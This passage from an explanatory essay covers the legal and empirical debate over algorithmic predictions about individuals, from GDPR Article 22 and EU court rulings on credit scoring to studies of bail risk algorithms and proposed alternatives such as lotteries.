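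The same amendment added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so they do not affect predictions of crime.

### The right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human get involved.

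Credit agencies could once argue that they only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Agencies can still sell scores if an exception under EU data protection law applies, or if lenders give other evidence enough weight.

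In 2025 the court ruled in another case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated system used their data. Giving them a complicated formula is not enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may help. That year Hamburg's data protection authority fined a finance company €492,000 for failing to explain properly why it had automatically rejected customers' credit card applications.

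Article 22 itself has not changed, although the Commission has proposed clarifying that companies may automate a decision even when a human could have made it. The Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop this change in an early draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the wider package in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that month that the Parliament's political camps were still far from agreement.

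The right to contest works best against factual mistakes. An applicant can prove that a lender recorded the wrong income, but disputing a forecast based on correct data is much harder. Even people who know that a system scored them may lack the time or money for a legal challenge. Acting as a group can help. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles on the German news site netzpolitik.org, mentions Uber drivers who requested their data under the GDPR to defend their rights as workers.

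### The case for not predicting

Some critics think no safeguard can make certain uses of prediction acceptable. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan examine systems that make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their futures. They studied eight uses, including predictions of job performance, child maltreatment and school dropout, and identified seven recurring flaws.

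Wang and colleagues identify several flaws in systems that use predictions to make decisions about people. An institution may have an accurate forecast and still not know what to do, as Wisconsin's schools found. The data often measure the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes. Wang and colleagues also argue that many life outcomes are hard to predict, and that giving people a proper way to contest decisions would use up much of the time and money that automation is supposed to save. They conclude that these flaws undermine developers' usual claims that the systems are accurate, fair and efficient, so developers should have to show that a system is legitimate before anyone uses it.

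The main reply is that human decisions often depend on predictions too. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial has to predict whether that person will come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could do this better than judges, using several hundred thousand cases from New York City.

The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The researchers therefore started with the people lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate. They could then compare how many of the defendants left free by the algorithm missed court with how many of those released by the stricter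 judge did.

The researchers estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

These results are strong evidence that removing an algorithm can leave people with worse predictions. An algorithm can also be easier to audit than a judge, because an investigator can change one detail of a case and run the algorithm again, which is impossible with a judge. But this works only if the algorithm's owner gives investigators access.

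Bail decisions are unusually well suited to prediction. New York judges were legally supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, and the courts found out fairly soon whether the defendant did. An employer wants many things from a new worker that are harder to measure and may take years to show.

The New York study was also a simulation. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score, though a much simpler one than the one in the New York study. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the requirement led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. She also found that it did not reduce missed court dates or crime.

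Institutions can also avoid forecasting individuals. A court could release everyone charged with certain minor offences, and an oversubscribed school could hold a lottery. Some of the people released would miss court, and the lottery would sometimes pass over the pupil who most needs the place. But anyone could understand these rules, and nobody would lose an opportunity because of a model's forecast of their behaviour.
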